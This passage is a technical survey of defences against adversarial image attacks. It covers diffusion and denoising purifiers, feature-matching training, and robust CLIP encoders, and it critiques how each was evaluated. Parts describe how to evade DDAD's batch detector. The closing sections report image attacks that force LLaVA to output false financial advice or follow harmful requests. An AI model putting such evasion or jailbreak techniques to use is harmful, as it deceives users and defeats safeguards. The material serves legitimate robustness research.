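As t goes from 0 to 1, aₜ falls from 1 to almost 0 and the image fades into noise. The network learns to predict z from xₜ, using a squared-error loss. Since xₜ is known, a prediction of z also gives a prediction of x, so training amounts to restoring the clean image. The loss is therefore a generator term whose input is a noisy image instead of an attacked one.

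DiffPure (2022) uses such a model to purify incoming images. It adds noise to the image up to an intermediate time, typically t = 0.1 or 0.15, and then runs the denoising steps back to t = 0. The added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, and the gap between them never grows as t increases. Chen and Lu explain that t therefore has to be large enough to remove the attack but small enough to preserve the content of the image.

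In the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, noise alone cannot remove the attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves the score by about 0.3, because the L2 norm of the weights is 1. An attack of 0.03 per pixel moves it by 3. The attack still outweighs noise ten times its size, so the denoising steps must remove most of it. They do this by replacing fine detail with detail typical of the training images.

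Clean images lose detail in the same way. Chen and Lu measured how much several purifiers changed clean ImageNet images, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the change is smaller. The ratio was 25.5 decibels for DiffPure and 34.8 for MAEP. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, these correspond to typical pixel changes of about 0.053 and 0.018, so DiffPure alters a clean image more than an attacker limited to 8/255 (about 0.031) could. A ResNet-50 classified 80.85% of clean ImageNet images correctly with no defense, 70.01% with DiffPure and 77.97% with MAEP.

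Chen and Lu trace the loss of accuracy to a difference in training. Classifiers usually train on images with altered colours, rotations and other variations, but diffusion models usually don't, because they would then generate unnatural pictures. A diffusion purifier may therefore pull an unusual image towards its own training images even when the classifier could have recognised it without purification. To test this, they recoloured ImageNet with colour styles taken from other images. Three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, lost about twice as much accuracy on the recoloured images as MAEP did.

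### Why pixel error is a poor guide

A purifier can come close to the clean image and still fail. In the linear example, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and the image has a score of 1. An attack of 0.1 per pixel lowers the score by 10. Suppose a denoiser removes 85% of the attack and leaves 0.015 per pixel, still pointing in the attack's direction. The residue lowers the score by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.015 = 1.5

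The score is now −0.5 and the label flips.

If the residue has the same size but a random sign at each pixel, most of the changes cancel out. The standard deviation of the score is then

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.015 = 0.015

The score stays close to 1, and the label is safe.

A pixel loss is the same for both residues, whether it uses absolute or squared differences, yet one residue moves the score 100 times as far as the other. To preserve the correct label by shrinking the residue evenly, the denoiser would have to remove more than 90% of the attack. It could instead reverse the sign of the residue at half the pixels, which would eliminate the shift in the score without changing the pixel error. Only a loss that involves the classifier would reward this second solution.

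In a deep network, the residue can also grow from layer to layer until it changes the prediction. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect.

Chen and Lu tested two diffusion purifiers that had nearly the same average pixel error on clean ImageNet images but protected the classifier very differently. DDA, which was designed to repair ordinary image corruption such as blur, had a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.51 decibels on those images, and DiffPure had 25.50. Under an oblivious AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the ResNet-50 had 67.11% accuracy behind DiffPure and 1.37% behind DDA. DDA uses a low-pass filter to keep its output close to the incoming image, which may also preserve part of the attack. The signal-to-noise ratios come from clean images, so they do not directly measure how much of the attack remains.

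### Comparing losses on the same purifier

Liao and colleagues tried four losses on their denoiser. The pixel loss gave the classifier little protection, even against oblivious attacks. The losses on features, logits and labels all worked much better in the same tests, with only small differences among them.

*General Adversarial Defense Against Black-box Attacks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) independently compares several published purifiers, each retrained for the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The PGD attack images were computed on a different network with no purifier. With APE-GAN, which uses pixel-level losses, the classifier's accuracy was 41.9%. It was 80.0% with the denoiser of Liao and colleagues and 79.0% with NRP, which combines pixel and feature losses. Each purifier kept its original architecture, so the loss is not the only difference. Under two other attacks, DeepFool and C&W,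 accuracy was about 89% or 90% with all three. Those attacks look for the smallest change that fools a network, and such a small change is probably easier to remove.

#### Features from a separate network

Liao and colleagues compute their feature loss from the activations of the classifier they want to protect. Sivamani instead used activations from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and kept its weights frozen. The autoencoder's loss adds the squared differences in activations at three VGG layers to the squared pixel error, with each term weighted so that large layers do not dominate.

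The tests used CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale and reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. The attacker ran 100 steps of PGD with full knowledge of the classifier but none of the autoencoder. Accuracy with the autoencoder was 38.5%, compared with 42.2% with Liao and colleagues' denoiser. On MNIST the two were almost equal, at 83.0% and 83.3%.

These figures are not comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 results, because the budget was 0.2, more than six times the standard 8/255. They are also weak evidence for the VGG losses, because Sivamani reports no autoencoder trained on pixel error alone. The undefended classifier's listed accuracy under each attack is the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests an error in at least one of the tables.

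#### Reconstruction, masking and TRADES-style losses

Chen and Lu compared more losses under a single test, AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack was oblivious in every row. P stands for the purifier, x for the clean image and x′ for the attacked one.

| Loss | Differences it penalises | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | | 94.78% | 0% |
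| DISCO | P(x′) and x | 89.26% | 85.33% |
| Reconstruction | P(x′) and x; P(x) and x | 94.74% | 82.73% |
| Masked, then fine-tuned | Hidden patches and x; later P(x′) and x | 92.85% | 61.46% |
| TRADES-style, pixels | P(x) and x; P(x′) and P(x) | 94.75% | 0.85% |
| TRADES-style, latent | P(x) and x; encoder outputs for x′ and x | 94.64% | 38.16% |
| MAEP | Visible and hidden patches and x | 92.30% | 88.73% |

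Including clean images in the reconstruction loss almost eliminates the drop in clean accuracy. MAEP lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 6 points. Masking alone is much less effective than masking combined with the visible patches.

The pixel version of the TRADES-style loss fails almost completely. Its accuracies are nearly the same as with no purifier, which suggests that the network learned to pass images through unchanged. Doing so already gives a small total loss, because an unchanged clean image has no reconstruction error and an unchanged attacked image differs from the clean one by at most 8/255 per pixel. But the same network would also have a small loss under plain reconstruction, and training with that loss reached 82.73% accuracy. The weighting of the terms or the course of training must therefore also have contributed to the failure.

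#### Aligning pixels and features

Xu and colleagues recommend a pixel loss with nearly the same form as the one that failed for Chen and Lu:

‖G(x) − x‖ + ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖

The usual alternative compares both of the generator's outputs with the clean image x. Xu and colleagues argue that the two outputs are closer to each other than to x when training begins, so matching them to each other is easier. They tested both versions, then added losses that involve the frozen classifier. They call these feature-level losses, but one is a label term (the cross-entropy after purification) and another is a feature term. A third, class alignment, compares the average features of each class and pushes different classes apart.

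The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 PGD images computed without the purifier. In the last column, the purifier is placed before a classifier it was not trained with.

| Purifier losses | Clean accuracy | PGD, same classifier | PGD, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 95.1% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| Pixel, both outputs compared with x | 92.9% | 49.5% | 18.1% |
| Pixel, outputs compared with each other | 90.4% | 66.4% | 44.5% |
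| Pixel, both compared with x, plus feature and label | 92.5% | 74.1% | 59.9% |
| Pixel, compared with each other, plus feature and label | 90.7% | 78.2% | 67.1% |
| The same, plus class alignment | 90.7% | 81.4% | 73.3% |

The feature and label terms add 12 to 25 points for the original classifier and 23 to 42 points for the new one. The gain is larger for the new classifier even though losses based on one network's activations could easily have produced a purifier that suits only that network. Apparently the two classifiers are sensitive to much of the same residue.

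The 66.4% here is hard to reconcile with the 0.85% that Chen and Lu found. Xu and colleagues add a discriminator and a comparison of VGG features to their pixel-level losses, and either could discourage the network from leaving the attack in place. Their attack is also weaker because it comes from a different network, whereas Chen and Lu attacked the classifier directly.

Xu and colleagues also removed terms from the complete loss one at a time. Accuracy under PGD fell from 81.4% to 60.7% without the feature term, to 62.5% without the label term, and to 72.8% without the pixel reconstruction loss. Each term therefore seems to contribute something the others do not replace.

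These drops do not measure each term's separate contribution. Removing any one of class alignment's three parts lowered accuracy to between 70.6% and 73.8%, but removing all three left it at 78.2%. Some parts must therefore lower accuracy when another is missing, perhaps because the weights work only when all three are present.

One test assumed a better-informed attacker, who knew the training data and the method but not the purifier's weights. This attacker trained a substitute purifier and used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs a defence normally in the forward pass but replaces its gradient with a simpler approximation in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 74.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that BPDA cannot bypass their defence, but an attacker with the real purifier's weights could reduce accuracy further.

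#### Generative cleaning

Yuan and He (2020), in *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, gave equal weight to three losses: squared pixel error, the difference in VGG-19 features, and cross-entropy on the label. Their purifier first applies a cosine transform, which concentrates most of an image in a few large coefficients, and sets the small ones to zero. A generator then cleans the result several times, receiving its previous output each time, and another network merges the cleaned versions.

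On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the reported accuracy is 91.65% on clean images and 88.61% under a ten-step PGD attack with access to the whole system, including the feedback loops. With additional adversarial training, accuracy under BPDA was 85.77%.

These attacks may not have been strong enough. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in July 2026 had 75.28% accuracy under attack, more than 13 points below the PGD result. Ten-step PGD also lowered accuracy no more than one-step FGSM, which left it at 88.51%. Setting small coefficients to zero blocks the gradient, so ordinary PGD has little gradient to use. BPDA is meant for such cases, but its success depends on how well it approximates the missing gradient.

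Yuan and He ablate parts of the network rather than losses, so their results do not show which of the three losses matters. Without the feedback loop, accuracy was 78.46% under PGD but only 19.37% under BPDA. A second cleaning pass raised accuracy under BPDA to about 79%. This could be because repeated cleaning removes the attack, or because BPDA approximates a longer chain of networks less accurately.

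### Using a purifier on another dataset

Someone who wants to protect a classifier may not have a purifier trained on the same kind of images. Chen and Lu tested this by swapping CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 classes. The figures are robust accuracies under an oblivious AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, trained on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, trained on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, trained on CIFAR-10 |
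|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.45% | 69.00% | 61.19% | 40.00% |
| DISCO | 85.33% | 87.44% | 76.91% | 69.22% |
| MAEP | 88.73% | 84.73% | 76.22% | 68.75% |

When transferred between the two datasets, DiffPure loses about 20 points in each direction. MAEP loses 4 and 7, while DISCO loses 8 in one direction and gains 2 in the other. A plausible explanation is that denoisers trained on pairs of attacked and clean images mainly learn what attacks look like, which changes little between the datasets, whereas a diffusion model learns what the images look like.

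Chen and Lu interpret the result as further evidence that diffusion purifiers pull images towards their training data. The clean accuracies do not fit this interpretation well. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 81.66% without a purifier, 81.00% with DiffPure trained on CIFAR-10, and 61.98% with DiffPure trained on CIFAR-100. If the CIFAR-10 purifier had pulled the images towards the wrong dataset, clean accuracy should have fallen by more than 0.66 points. That purifier may instead have changed the images less, which would explain both its higher clean accuracy and its lower robust accuracy.

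MAEP also transferred to much larger images. After training only on CIFAR-10, it gave an ImageNet classifier 70.62% accuracy under an oblivious AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 73.94% after training on ImageNet. DiffPure, trained on ImageNet, had 67.11%.

The CIFAR-100 results contain direct evidence that oblivious attacks overstate robustness. MAEP's robust accuracy of 76.22% is higher than its clean accuracy of 73.67%. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy under a worst-case attack, because the attacker may leave any image unchanged, so images misclassified when clean would still count as errors. The result makes sense only if MAEP processes images as if they had been attacked, and so classifies them more accurately when they have been.

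### Purifiers under adaptive attack

A diffusion purifier is random, so the same image produces a different gradient on each run. Adaptive attacks account for this by averaging the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several purifiers under PGD with EOT, using 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 gradient samples per step.

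Their figures can be set beside those of Chen and Lu, since both used the same classifier architecture, a WideResNet-28-10, and a budget of 8/255:

| Purifier | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAEP | AutoAttack, oblivious | 92.30% | 88.73% | Chen and Lu |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack, oblivious | 89.58% | 89.45% | Chen and Lu |
| DiffPure | BPDA with EOT | 89.02% | 81.40% | Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues |
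| DiffPure | PGD with EOT, adaptive | 90.07% | 46.84% | Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues |
| Diffusion purifier from 2023 | PGD with EOT, adaptive | 90.16% | 55.82% | Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues |
| DDAD | PGD with EOT, adaptive | 94.16% | 67.53% | Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues |

DiffPure falls from 89.45% to 46.84% when the attack takes the purifier into account. MAEP's 88.73% was measured in the oblivious setting, where the attack ignores the purifier, so it does not show whether MAEP is more robust than DDAD. Chen and Lu defend this setting as practical and report no adaptive test. MAEP may be easier to attack than DiffPure because at test time it is a single network with no random masking, so an attacker can compute its gradient directly.

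#### DDAD: matching batches instead of images

DDAD uses the denoiser design of Liao and colleagues but drops the comparison between each output and its clean original. It compares whole batches, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 · E[k(x, v)]

Here x and x′ are two clean images, v and v′ are two denoised images, E is the average over such pairs, and k measures how similar two images are. If the batches come from the same distribution, images are as similar across batches as within them, and the result is zero. Because k depends partly on features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, the MMD is a kind of feature term, although it compares batches instead of matched pairs.

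Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues motivate the loss with a bound for two-class problems. A classifier's error on attacked images is at most its error on clean images plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions. The bound assumes that an attack never changes an image's correct label. A denoiser could break that assumption by turning every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat. Its output could then match the clean distribution perfectly, yet every label would be wrong. DDAD's training loss therefore includes cross-entropy with a weight of 0.01. The denoiser trains on attacked images with added Gaussian noise, and the classifier stays frozen.

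At test time, DDAD uses the MMD again, as a detector. It compares each incoming batch of 100 images with a batch of known clean ones. If the discrepancy is below a threshold, the images go straight to the classifier. Otherwise they pass through the denoiser first.

The detector accounts for most of the high clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser alone had 85.07% clean accuracy and 71.76% robust accuracy. Adding the detector raised clean accuracy by 9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4. The best adversarially trained network of the same size in the paper's table had 87.51% clean accuracy and 63.38% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DDAD had 78.61% clean accuracy and 53.85% robust accuracy, compared with 71.48% and 38.71% for DiffPure.

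A weakness in the adaptive attack on DDAD may inflate these figures. As published, the attack changes the images to raise the sum of the MMD and 0.01 times the label loss. Raising the MMD makes the batch easier to detect, so an attacker who wants to avoid the denoiser would lower it.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 53.75% with a threshold of 0.025 to 0.46% with a threshold of 0.030, because at the higher threshold the attacked batches passed as clean and reached the unprotected classifier. The chosen threshold was 0.020, so an attacker who reduced the discrepancy by about a third might cause the same drop in accuracy.

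Attackers can also exploit batches that mix clean and attacked images. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues found that the detector tends to treat a batch as clean when most of its images are. An attacker who submits one altered image among 99 ordinary ones would then have to fool only the classifier, which has had no adversarial training.

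## The feature term: keeping internal representations close

Liao and colleagues use a feature loss to train a denoiser, which changes the image and leaves the classifier as it is. The same loss can train the classifier, so that an attack on the image barely changes the classifier's activations. If the activations before the last layer stay the same, so does the prediction.

Researchers usually combine the feature term with a label term. On standard image classifiers, most of the reported gains in robustness shrink or disappear under stronger attacks. The feature term has a clearer benefit for CLIP, which has to work on tasks that no labeled training set covers.

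### Ways to compare features

The simplest feature term is a squared distance:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖²

F(x) denotes the activations of one layer, often the last before the logits. Adversarial logit pairing instead penalizes the distance between the logits of a clean example and those of its adversarial counterpart. A feature distance can also serve as the attack's objective, as in feature scattering, or limit the size of the perturbation, as in perceptual adversarial training.

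Li, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Feature Matching*, found that matching the raw activations of the last convolutional layer was not effective. They suggest that much of what this layer represents has little to do with the class. They compare class activation maps instead, which show the parts of an image that raise the score of a given class. In its usual form, the map for the correct class c is

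M(x) = ReLU( Σₖ gₖ · Aₖ )

Aₖ is the k-th feature map of the layer, gₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to Aₖ, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The feature term is the squared distance between M(x + δ) and M(x). On an ordinary network, an attack with a budget of 8/255 moved the highlighted region from a barracouta to other parts of the picture, and the network classified the image as a sea snake.

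A discriminator like the one in a GAN offers a third kind of comparison. It learns to distinguish the features of clean images from those of attacked images, while the classifier learns to make it fail. *A3T* (Erraqabi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) tried this on MNIST, and *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2021) extended it to larger datasets. Because a discriminator compares distributions, an attacked image only needs features that a clean image could plausibly have, rather than the same features as its own clean original.

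### One training step with a discriminator

Adversarial Feature Desensitization, or AFD, splits a ResNet-18 into a feature extractor F and a classifier C, which is just the last linear layer. The discriminator D receives the features and the correct label y. It should output a positive number for clean images and a negative one for attacked images. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. PGD computes an attacked version x′ of every image x.
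2. F and C take a gradient step that lowers the cross-entropy on the clean images.
3. D takes a step that lowers S(−D(F(x), y)) + S(D(F(x′), y)).
4. F takes a step that lowers S(−D(F(x′), y)).

Here S(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), which is close to zero when t is very negative and close to t when t is large. If D outputs 2 for a clean image and −2 for its attacked version, the discriminator's loss is 0.25 and the extractor's is 2.13, so training strongly pushes the extractor to change the attacked features. If D outputs 0 for both because it cannot tell them apart, the losses are 1.39 and 0.69.

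No step in AFD trains C to classify attacked images correctly. AFD relies on their features becoming similar enough to those of clean images for C to classify both correctly. Unlike AFD, the full version of A3T includes a label term on attacked images. A3T also uses FGSM instead of PGD and does not give the discriminator the label.

Most of the computation goes into the attack. Bashivan and colleagues found that their method took 31% longer to train than PGD training and 4% longer than TRADES.

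### The domain-adaptation bound

The method comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. With clean images as the first kind and attacked images as the second, a standard result gives a bound much like the one behind DDAD:

error on attacked images ≤ error on clean images + d/2 + c

The distance d measures how well a classifier of a given type could separate clean features from attacked ones. The discriminator estimates d as 2·|α − 1|, where α is the share of clean features it recognises plus the share of attacked features it recognises. If it recognises 60% of each, α is 1.2 and d is 0.4, so the attacked error can exceed the clean error by at most 0.2 plus c. A perfect discriminator gives d = 2, which makes the bound useless.

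Bashivan and colleagues found that this estimate closely tracked the real gap between error on clean images and error on attacked images in CIFAR-10, even for attacks the discriminator had not seen in training.

The term c in the bound is constant only for a given set of features, and training changes the features. In the original theorem, c is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could have on both kinds of data. As in the cat-and-dog example for DDAD, an extractor that swapped the features of two classes under attack could bring d to zero while making c large. AFD guards against this by giving the discriminator the label, so attacked cats have to resemble clean cats. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead adds a second output to the discriminator that predicts the class of each attacked image.

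The other gap is that the upper bound on the attacked error, when measured with PGD, does not cover stronger attacks, because d is estimated from the features of attacked images and a stronger attack produces different features. Bashivan and colleagues rely on this bound when they argue that AFD, which minimises it, should generalise well to stronger attacks.

### Constant and nearly constant features

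A network can trivially minimize the feature term by producing identical activations for every image, which also fools every discriminator. A label term on clean images discourages this solution but still allows milder forms of collapse.

Scaling down a network's features reduces the feature distance without making the network more robust. For example, dividing all the features by 10 and multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 reduces the squared feature distance by a factor of 100, but leaves the network's predictions and an attack's success rate unchanged. AFD prevents this by normalising the features.

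Features can also lose all information that the training labels do not require. Bashivan and colleagues counted how many dimensions explain 99% of the variation in AFD's features and found 6 on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 76 on CIFAR-100. Nine is the fewest dimensions in which ten classes can all be equally far apart. A network that only has to recognise those ten classes may need no more than that, but its features would probably be of little use for other tasks.

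A discriminator adds the risk of mode collapse, a common failure of GANs in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. In this case, the attacked features would resemble only a small part of the clean ones. AFD has two versions, one with an ordinary GAN loss and one with a Wasserstein GAN loss, which is less prone to this failure. Bashivan and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the Wasserstein version did better in most of their tests.

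Wu and colleagues use a triplet loss, which has a built-in penalty for identical features:

max( distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + τ, 0 )

An adapter splits the features into a robust and a non-robust part. The anchor a is the robust part for a clean image, p is the robust part for the attacked image, and n is a non-robust part. If all three are identical, the loss is τ, not zero. But the loss can still reach zero if the robust part is the same for every image and the non-robust part is another constant far enough away, so the method also needs its cross-entropy terms.

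### Why a small average distance is not enough

Even informative features can be close together on average and still leave the classifier vulnerable. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. If an attack shifts the features by Δ, the lead of the correct class y over another class k changes by

(w_y − w_k) · Δ

where w_y and w_k are the two classes' weight vectors. Only the part of Δ along w_y − w_k matters, so feature distance ignores direction just as pixel error does. With 512 features and a w_y − w_k of length 1, a shift of length 1 typically changes the lead by about 1/√512, or 0.044, in a random direction, but by 1 in the worst direction.

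Averaging also hides how the shift is spread across images. An average shift of 0.1 could mean that every image moves by 0.1, or that one image in ten moves by 1 and the rest don't move. If every image has a lead of 0.5 and the shifts point in the worst direction, the attacker flips no predictions in the first case and a tenth of them in the second.

Limiting the largest possible shift for every image would solve both problems, because the lead cannot change by more than the length of w_y − w_k times the length of Δ. But training only lowers the average of the shifts that its attack finds.

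Bashivan and colleagues tested a plain distance term on MNIST by adding the average of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ to the classification loss. The network reached about 80% robust accuracy but did poorly against stronger and unfamiliar attacks. AFD with the Wasserstein loss reached 97.68% accuracy under PGD.

### Adding a feature term to a label term

Erraqabi and colleagues compared all four combinations of a label term on attacked images and a discriminator, always with a label term on clean images. The results are for a small network on MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, averaged over ten runs:

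| Added to the clean label term | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.18% | 25.37% |
| Attacked label term | 98.89% | 94.45% |
| Feature term | 97.77% | 89.74% |
| Attacked label term and feature term | 98.72% | 96.10% |

The feature term alone recovers most of the lost accuracy. Adding it to the attacked label term removes about 30% of the remaining errors. However, the networks were trained and tested only against FGSM. Training against a one-step attack like FGSM can leave a network with no accuracy against PGD, so these results are little evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

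AFD's evaluation includes AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.031, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 36.14% |
| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.30% | 43.48% |
| AFD, ordinary GAN loss | 86.82% | 44.35% | 34.46% |
| AFD, Wasserstein loss | 85.95% | 59.38% | 37.33% |

Under PGD, the Wasserstein version is 19 points ahead of PGD training and 6 ahead of TRADES. Under AutoAttack, it leads PGD training by 1 point and trails TRADES by 6. Most of its apparent advantage therefore comes from harmful inputs that PGD fails to find. The baselines are also weak, since Jia and colleagues reached 49.06% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 trained with learned attack settings and only a label loss.

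On MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the Wasserstein version of AFD and PGD training differ by at most 0.3 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. AFD is more accurate than PGD training on clean images from the two harder datasets, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 on Tiny ImageNet. In these tests, the feature term improved clean accuracy more than robustness.

Hou and colleagues report much larger gains for class-aware domain adaptation, or CADA, also with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

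| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.28% | 63.05% | 33.18% | 48.96% |
| Logit pairing | 83.82% | 62.07% | 33.51% | 53.21% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 69.54% | 40.50% | 54.85% |
| CADA | 86.55% | 73.93% | 71.31% | 71.59% |

A PGD accuracy of 71.59% is hard to believe for such a small network trained without extra data. Jia and colleagues' much larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.61% under AutoAttack. Hou and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and CADA's accuracy under their 20-step attacks was less than 3 points lower than under FGSM. The BIM results are also odd. BIM is essentially PGD without the random start, yet the PGD-trained model's accuracy is 16 points lower under BIM than under PGD, so the two attacks may not have had equivalent settings.

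The CIFAR-100 results are more plausible and resemble AFD's. CADA and TRADES have almost the same PGD accuracy (29.42% and 29.29%), but CADA's clean accuracy is 8.5 points higher. Hou and colleagues say clean accuracy is higher because the main classifier never trains directly on attacked images. Only the discriminator's class output uses those images' labels.

They also trained versions with just one of the discriminator's two outputs. Their charts show that each version improves on ordinary training and that the two outputs together work best. Accuracy drops sharply under BIM with only the class output but is more stable with only the clean-or-attacked output, which suggests that aligning the features helps against attacks that differ from the training attack.

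Li and colleagues report 45.87% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with PGD training, 46.28% with logit pairing, and 52.95% with both logit pairing and activation map matching. These tests used only the first 1,000 test images and did not include AutoAttack. The loss also penalises the size of the maps. Because the maps contain gradients of the class score, this penalty may weaken the gradients that PGD follows as well as make the network more stable.

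Like MAEP on CIFAR-100, the network that Wu and colleagues trained with their adapter was more accurate under attack than on clean images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 97.6% under PGD and 94.3% on clean images. The attack images came from the original network, so they did not target the tested network with its adapter.

### TeCoA and FARE: labels or embeddings for CLIP

Most of these experiments train and test a network on the same classes. CLIP's image encoder can be used with any set of classes, because the classes are named in prompts. Using it on a task it wasn't specifically trained for is called zero-shot classification. Robust fine-tuning has to make the encoder resist attacks without losing this ability.

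Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which uses a label term. It compares an attacked image z with the prompts for all ImageNet classes:

−log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ]

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder, tₖ is the prompt for class k, and cos is cosine similarity. PGD searches for a z that raises this loss, and training then lowers the loss at that z. TeCoA improved robust accuracy over the original CLIP by more than 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

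FARE replaces the label term with a feature term. Both the attack and the training use

‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the frozen original encoder and x is the clean image.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss compares images only with the ImageNet prompts, so training can distort how images relate to other text. The cosine similarity in the loss also doesn't depend on the length of the image vector, so training can change that length arbitrarily. Changing the length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but many language models that take images as input use the vector without normalizing it.

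They also prove that a small feature distance limits how far the cosine with any text t can move:

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / max(‖φ(x)‖, ‖φ₀(x)‖)

The proof works for any two image vectors, so it also covers the vector of an attacked image, but the guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.25 with the correct prompt and 0.23 with the runner-up. The bound rules out a change in the prediction only if the distance between the two image vectors is less than 0.5% of the longer one's length.

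The comparison below uses ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet for two epochs. The number after each method is its training budget in units of 1/255. The robust accuracies come from two of AutoAttack's attacks with 100 steps each.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
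| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE has about 7 points higher clean accuracy at each training budget. FARE's advantage is largest on specialised classes that ImageNet labels do not separate well. On a dataset of car models, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA-2 but only to 70.5% with FARE-2.

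The robustness results on the other datasets are closer. FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by 3.6 points at 2/255 and by 0.5 points at 4/255. The lead at 4/255 depends on PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images. FARE-4's accuracy on PCAM is 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under both attacks, which is what we would expect from a classifier that gave nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the two encoders are practically equal at 4/255, averaging 31.0% and 30.9%.

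FARE also loses more accuracy than TeCoA when the attack exceeds the training budget. At 4/255, FARE-2 is 6.5 points behind TeCoA-2. Schlarmann and colleagues saw the same pattern with a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, trained at 1/255. FARE and TeCoA were almost equal on the zero-shot datasets at that budget, with 38.0% and 38.2%, but at 4/255 their accuracy fell to 2.9% and 9.6%.

#### Using the encoders in a vision-language model

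LLaVA is a language model that reads images through CLIP's encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that encoder without retraining anything else and tested the system on two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks. The average scores, which combine different metrics, were:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
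| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE does better in every column at the same training budget, probably because LLaVA was trained on the original vectors and FARE keeps its vectors close to them.

In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as false financial advice. With 10,000 attack steps, the attack succeeded on every image when LLaVA used its original encoder. At a budget of 4/255, it succeeded on 2.0% of images with FARE-2, 3.3% with TeCoA-2, and none with the versions trained at 4/255.

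TeCoA and FARE were about equally effective against images designed to make LLaVA follow harmful requests. At a budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests using the original encoder, 14 using TeCoA-4 and 15 using FARE-4. Without an attack, it complied with 12 to 14. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

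Later methods combine the two approaches, but their results are hard to compare across papers because the tests differ. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses two settings, a 2-step attack at 1/255 following TeCoA and a 10-step attack at 2/255 following FARE. The perturbation budget alone makes a large difference. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) measured 38.43% robust accuracy for TeCoA at 1/255 and 26.33% at 2/255.

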